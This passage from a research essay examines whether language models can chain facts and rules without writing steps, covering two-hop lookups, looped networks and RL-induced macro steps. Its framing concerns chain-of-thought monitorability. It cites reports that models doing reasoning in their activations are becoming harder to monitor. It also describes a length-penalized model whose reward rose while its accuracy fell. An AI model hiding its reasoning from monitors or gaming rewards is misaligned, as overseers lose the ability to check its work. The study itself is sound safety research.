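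This may also be why storing the facts in the right order didn't help Llama 3. Its middle layers learned the birthplaces from questions that named Hay, so they may have been unable to use a representation of Hay that the lower layers produced from "Russ's spouse".

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trace the failure to how the network represents the bridge entity. Nothing in the usual training data forces a small network to represent "Mary" as an answer in the same way as "Mary" in a question. To demonstrate this, they replaced the bridge entity's name in a second-hop question with the activations that a first-hop question produced, and the network could not find the answer.

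They fixed this by adding trivial training examples that have the network read a bridge entity's name and output the same name. Networks of several designs then answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest version of the task, without having trained on any. Lin and colleagues suggest that large models get a similar benefit from pretraining, where they learn to copy and restate text.

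However, the networks seem to succeed through a shortcut and not by performing two lookups. Lin and colleagues show how this works in a one-layer network that just adds up a score for each possible answer from every word in the question:

- "Profession" raises the scores of all professions.
- "Mary" raises the score of "Mary", because of the copying examples, and of "doctor", because of the fact about her.
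- "John" raises the score of "Mary", because she is his mother. Training favors weights that reuse the same pattern, so "John" also acquires the rest of Mary's pattern and raises the score of "doctor".

The network now associates John directly with "doctor" without finding Mary. This shortcut works less well when each person has several relatives with different professions. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer network and a standard GPT-2-style network, which suggests that both use a similar shortcut.

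They report that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned large models also correlate with a direct association between the subject and the answer. They also cite a 2026 study by Liu and others in which the answer was sometimes detectable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which conflicts with the order that Biran and colleagues found. A correct answer without written steps may therefore come from one merged association rather than two primitives in sequence, and a model that relies on such associations needs a separate one for every combination.

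Written steps avoid the mismatch between layers because the next pass reads "Mary" as an ordinary word, the form in which the network learned facts about her. Zhang and colleagues measured this mismatch in their standard network and found that a bridge entity's representation at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero to the representation of its written name at layer 1.

### How far current models get

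Newer models do much better on two-hop questions about facts from pretraining. In January 2026, without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of a set of two-hop questions and 34% of a set of three-hop questions. One three-hop question it got right required recalling Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the United States (Nebraska), and that state's flower (the goldenrod).

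| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The questions link unrelated facts through numbers, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Gemini's scores are in some doubt because users cannot switch off its hidden reasoning. Answers with visible signs of reasoning counted as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

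The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, though they contain no intermediate results and add no layers.

Recalling the facts seems harder than chaining them. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated both the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues also found that models can combine invented facts from the same prompt.

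The most recent measurements are from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about six minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the general trend.

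This is a large jump, but minutes of student time don't translate directly into steps inside a forward pass. A student spends much of the 40 minutes trying ideas that don't work, while a model may recognize a suitable method at once and may do many parts of the calculation in parallel. So we can't infer from the result how many dependent primitives Astra can chain without writing, and the result doesn't conflict with the limits on what one pass can compute for long inputs.

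### The link to pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain the model is about each token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

How well a model reasons without writing anything down seems to follow its base model's perplexity closely. Pachocki and a team at OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence from several sources and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity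 and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written steps.

A plausible reason is that ordinary text rarely spells out every inference, so a model can better predict the word after "the singer's widow," if it works out who the widow is within a single forward pass. Pretraining also presents the same fact in many contexts, sometimes as the first step of an inference and sometimes as the second, whereas the small networks failed on facts that had never served as a second step.

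However, a correlation between models could have other explanations. Developers who achieve lower perplexity usually improve the rest of their training too, and the fine-tuned models were trained further after pretraining. A cleaner test would apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different perplexities and measure unwritten reasoning before and after.

Progress in general ability is less closely tied to pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compared open reasoning models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%). Better text prediction can't explain these gains. Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause, but Ivanov's estimate doesn't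 separate its effect from that of other changes, such as better fine-tuning data.

If models learn to compose facts without writing mainly during pretraining, reinforcement learning can still produce real gains through text without improving that ability. For example, a base model might be able to chain two facts in one pass and ten in writing, but often stop writing too early. Training that fixes this habit would let it solve many more problems, even though it could still chain only two facts without writing. Such gains don't require a new way of combining facts inside a pass, which removes one reason to think that reinforcement learning must build new mechanisms for composition. The model might still need a new mechanism to decide what to write next, and measurements of unwritten reasoning can't detect that.

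### Feeding activations back into the network

A model can also reuse its layers without writing text if it is a looped network, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Zhang and colleagues built a looped network by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four. The second pass then had access to everything the bottom layers had learned, including the facts that the upper layers of the standard network couldn't use.

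One study tested looped networks on two-hop questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. Standard training had left accuracy on such questions near chance.

| Looped network and data | Only the second fact new to two-hop questions | Both facts new to two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
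| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 74% | 62% |

The looped network also represented bridge entities in a form that its lower layers could use. The similarity between a bridge entity's layer-5 representation and the representation of its written name rose from about zero to 0.81. Because the weights were shared, the network had to use the same format for both, so it could use an intermediate result without writing it down.

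GPT-6 Astra may also use a looped design, according to reports described by Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. If so, its lead in mathematics done without written steps may come as much from architecture as from better pretraining. The extra depth seems modest, though. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

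A network that loops a fixed number of times is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth, so it remains in TC0, the same complexity class as a single forward pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't compose long lists of card shuffles. This limit no longer applies if the number of loops can grow with the length of the input, *n*.

Each loop updates every position in the prompt at once, while a written step adds only one token. With suitable weights, a looped network can combine the card shuffles in pairs, one round per loop. It can finish a list of 1,024 shuffles in ten loops, whereas a model that writes the running order needs 1,024 steps. For a list of *n* shuffles, the number of loops grows with log *n*. A written chain of that length would not be enough, because it stays within TC0.

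Writing gives a model more memory than looping does. A looped network that adds no tokens has only the *n* positions of the prompt. If each position holds a fixed number of values with about log *n* bits each, the network's memory stays at about *n* log *n* bits however long it runs. A written chain adds a position with every token, and with polynomially many tokens it can solve every problem in P. Polynomially many loops cannot solve problems outside P either, since each loop takes polynomial time.

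Another design takes the vector from the network's last layer and uses it as the next input, in place of a token. This takes one pass per vector, just as written text takes one pass per token, but a vector can hold far more information. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The argument that keeps short written chains within TC0 relies on checking every possible chain in parallel, and there are too many possible chains of vectors for that. The same limit therefore doesn't automatically apply to short chains of vectors, though this doesn't prove that they are more powerful.

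Feeding activations back would also complicate the erasure test from the first section. A model that loops often enough could keep partial results in its activations, so its accuracy without a chain of thought would no longer measure what a single pass through its layers can do.

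## Can reinforcement learning move composition from the text into the weights?

Most of a model's ability to compose skills without writing out each step seems to come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning could also teach this ability if the reward favored solutions that skip written steps. The best evidence that this happens comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose models learned to merge several primitives into one written line, called a macro step, even though no training example contained one.

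### Rewriting "bae" as "a"

Their task is a rewriting puzzle with an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three longer strings, and no two letters share a string. A contraction is the reverse, replacing a string with its letter. Suppose "a" expands to "bc" and "c" expands to "ae". A model that applies one rule per line contracts "bae" in two lines:

- bae → bc
- bc → a

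Each line also contains a label between the two words that gives the position and the rule.

Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, always with one rule per line. They then trained it with GRPO on long words, each made by expanding a single letter many times. The model had to contract the word back to that letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if the final letter was right, the lines had the correct format, and each line began with the word that ended the previous one. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

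At Difficulty 1, a solution with one rule per line fits within the limit. At Difficulty 2, such a solution has one contraction too many, at Difficulty 3 two too many, and so on up to Difficulty 5. Training used only the first three levels. To solve the harder problems, a model usually has to save tokens by writing macro steps such as "bae → a", which is valid but skips the intermediate string "bc". It can also apply two independent rules in one line. If "b" expands to "dff", for example, then "dffae" can become "bc" in one step.

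### How macro steps appeared

At first, the successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule steps, and training made the model better at these. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. Lines that applied independent rules together became common later. By the end, most macro steps were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

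With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved three of 16 test problems at Difficulty 2, one of 16 at Difficulty 3 and none of the 32 at Difficulties 4 and 5. It had no successes in more than 32,000 attempts at those 32 problems, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at Difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

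Rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of problems improved faster at first, then leveled off, and fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. Most of the many merged steps it produced broke the rules. This fits how GRPO and rejection fine-tuning treat failed attempts. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. GRPO makes the step rarer, while rejection fine-tuning copies it from the successful attempt. The two methods would push the model in the same direction with unlimited samples and tiny updates, but their results differ because real training repeatedly uses small samples.

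Whether models developed macro steps also depended on the pretraining data. In the main experiment, the data generator gave each possible contraction four times its normal weight. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction was 4/7 instead of 1/4. This made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. Models pretrained with little or no extra weight on contractions never reliably developed macro steps. A control model also failed to develop them reliably when its data had as many contractions as a more successful model's, but in shorter runs.

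One possible reason is that "a" appears soon after "bae" in a run of contractions, so a network that learns to predict later lines might already weakly associate the two. The experiment doesn't test this.

### The same effect in a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through logic gates. An XOR gate outputs true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. To simplify A XOR (B XOR B), a model can first write that B XOR B is false and then that A XOR false is A, or it can use a macro step and write A directly.

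The researchers gave the gates meaningless names so that Qwen couldn't recall familiar identities. Supervised fine-tuning taught it what each gate did and how to eliminate one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit. When the limit was too short by one to four lines, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts.

After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one line too long, 20 that were two lines too long, 6 that were three too long and 4 that were four too long. All of these solutions contained a valid macro step. The table shows how often the model correctly used four simplifications that the fine-tuning examples had never shown in one step.

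| Simplification | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

### Is a macro step a new mechanism?

Since "bc" never appears in the text, the network has to combine the two rules in its activations. It can do this over several forward passes, because a line contains several tokens and later passes can use activations from earlier ones. The label between the words might also name one of the rules, which the researchers' check would miss because it compares only the words before and after a step. But this is still latent composition, because the first layer never receives the intermediate result as a written word.

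That is a problem even for (a), the claim that training does not change how a model executes primitives, because a model that could only choose among single-rule steps could never write "bae → a".

In the rewriting task, the model could plausibly have memorized "bae → a" as an extra rule. The paper's example grammar has 38 rules and only about 200 ways to substitute one of them into another, few enough for a network to store. But a memorized rule would still be something new in the weights, a new primitive instead of a way to combine old ones, so memorization would hardly support the claim that training adds nothing.

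Simple memorization is less likely in the Boolean task, because the variable names changed in every problem. The third simplification in the table also suggests that the model learned more than the two patterns it had practiced. However, the three simplifications the model could use all give X, so it may have learned a cruder rule, such as "drop a bracket that contains the same variable twice". X AND (Y XOR Y) would test this, because the crude rule gives X but the correct answer is false. The model's failure on the fourth simplification is less informative, because X AND Y can't be simplified by itself, so a model can't build that macro step by merging two single-gate eliminations.

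Another possible reply is that the pretrained model already gave macro steps a small probability. It must have, since GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. The score of zero at Difficulties 4 and 5 doesn't rule this out, because those problems need several macro steps in one solution, and the model could occasionally write each one without ever completing the whole sequence.

But a small starting probability for the correct answer is poor evidence that the model already had the relevant skill. During training, the software sampled only from the model's five most likely tokens. In an alphabet of 20 letters, "a" could be among the top five after "bae" by chance, without any computation that links the two rules. Training then has to turn a lucky guess into a reliable response to that particular string. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that on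 harder game puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been absent before but also reinforced wrong ones.

The reply is stronger for Qwen, whose pretraining data probably included identities like X XOR (Y XOR Y) = X. After learning in fine-tuning what the renamed gates did, the model might have been able to connect them with those identities. The fine-tuned model applied none of the four simplifications in one step, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

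Abdulsalam and colleagues checked the written steps but did not trace circuits, so we don't know whether the network first finds "c" and then uses it, as in a successful two-hop lookup, or recognizes "bae" as a whole. We also don't know whether it reuses its existing circuits for the two rules. If it does, the only new part might be a connection between them. Researchers could investigate this by swapping activations between problems, as Yao and colleagues did for two-step questions.

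### Learning merged steps from examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to merge steps. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied when this works, using long word problems with arithmetic modulo 23. In one problem, there is one whelk, three times as much celery, and four times as many cats as celery. Each solution in the training data used one of three styles.

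| Style | Written steps |
|---|---|
| Explicit | celery = 1 × 3 = 3; cats = 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Composed | cats = 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Implicit | cats = 3 × 4 = 12 |

The composed style shows both operations but leaves out the intermediate value. The implicit style leaves out the first operation but still shows its result, 3. In another version, each step covered four operations, and the implicit style showed only the last one.

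Models trained on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations could learn to solve longer ones in all three styles, but they needed more training when each step covered more operations. Training on the same 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once improved models that learned the composed style but harmed those that learned the implicit style. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the implicit style encourages memorization.

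Models that had seen only pairs of operations also failed when they had to split a pair. They could solve long problems with an even number of operations, but their accuracy stayed near the 1-in-23 chance level when the number was odd and one operation was left over. Reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, largely fixed this, even for much longer problems. The solutions became much longer when the reward first began to rise, then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first wrote every operation separately, then returned to pairs and wrote only the leftover operation on its own.

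Reinforcement learning can therefore move work into the text as well as out of it. But this experiment is not evidence that reinforcement learning built new mechanisms, because the Qwen and Llama models could almost certainly do a single addition before any of this training, and fine-tuning had already taught them the merged steps. Switching between single additions and merged steps fits (b), the claim that only step selection changes.

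### Pressure on length

In the rewriting and Boolean experiments, the token limit was too low to solve the harder problems one primitive at a time. This limit, rather than the need to compose rules, may have caused the macro steps. Running the same problems with a looser limit would help separate the two causes, but Abdulsalam and colleagues report no such run. Still, the objection is about when reinforcement learning builds such computations, not whether it can.

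Without a tight limit, training can lead a model to split steps rather than merge them. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) trained small models that reason through a series of image frames. On one task, reinforcement learning increased a 33-million-parameter model's average number of frames from 3.34 to 4.53. The model took smaller steps and made fewer errors in each. Merging steps saves space but makes each step harder, so a reward for correct answers alone may favor splitting them.

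Developers can push a model toward shorter responses by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this with GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. The last column of the table applies this formula to the paper's average results.

| Training updates | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
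|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

Accuracy fell by a third, but the reward rose because the shorter outputs reduced the penalty by more than the lost answers reduced the reward. The model had stopped writing out some of the work without learning to do it in its activations. Fifty updates may also be too few to learn this, since macro steps took thousands of iterations to spread in the rewriting task.

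A gentler penalty applies only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a longer correct one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simple versions of this often reduce performance too. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length-control methods across three models and found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Some shortening can therefore help, but it may only remove unnecessary text. Showing that work has moved into the weights would require accuracy to rise when the model writes no steps.

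*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* comes closer to this test. On the puzzles from the first section where written reasoning had little influence on the answer, the model trained to answer directly scored about five percentage points higher on average than the model trained with written reasoning. It scored 18 points lower on the other puzzles. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve answers without written steps or a length penalty. But some of these gains may come from puzzle-specific shortcuts, so they don't show that the model learned to combine primitives in its activations.

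Pachocki and the OpenAI team tie unwritten reasoning to pretraining and architecture, and they link reinforcement learning to a different ability, control over what the chain of thought reveals. Large models could still use macro steps, because a model can merge a few familiar operations and need written text for the rest of a problem.
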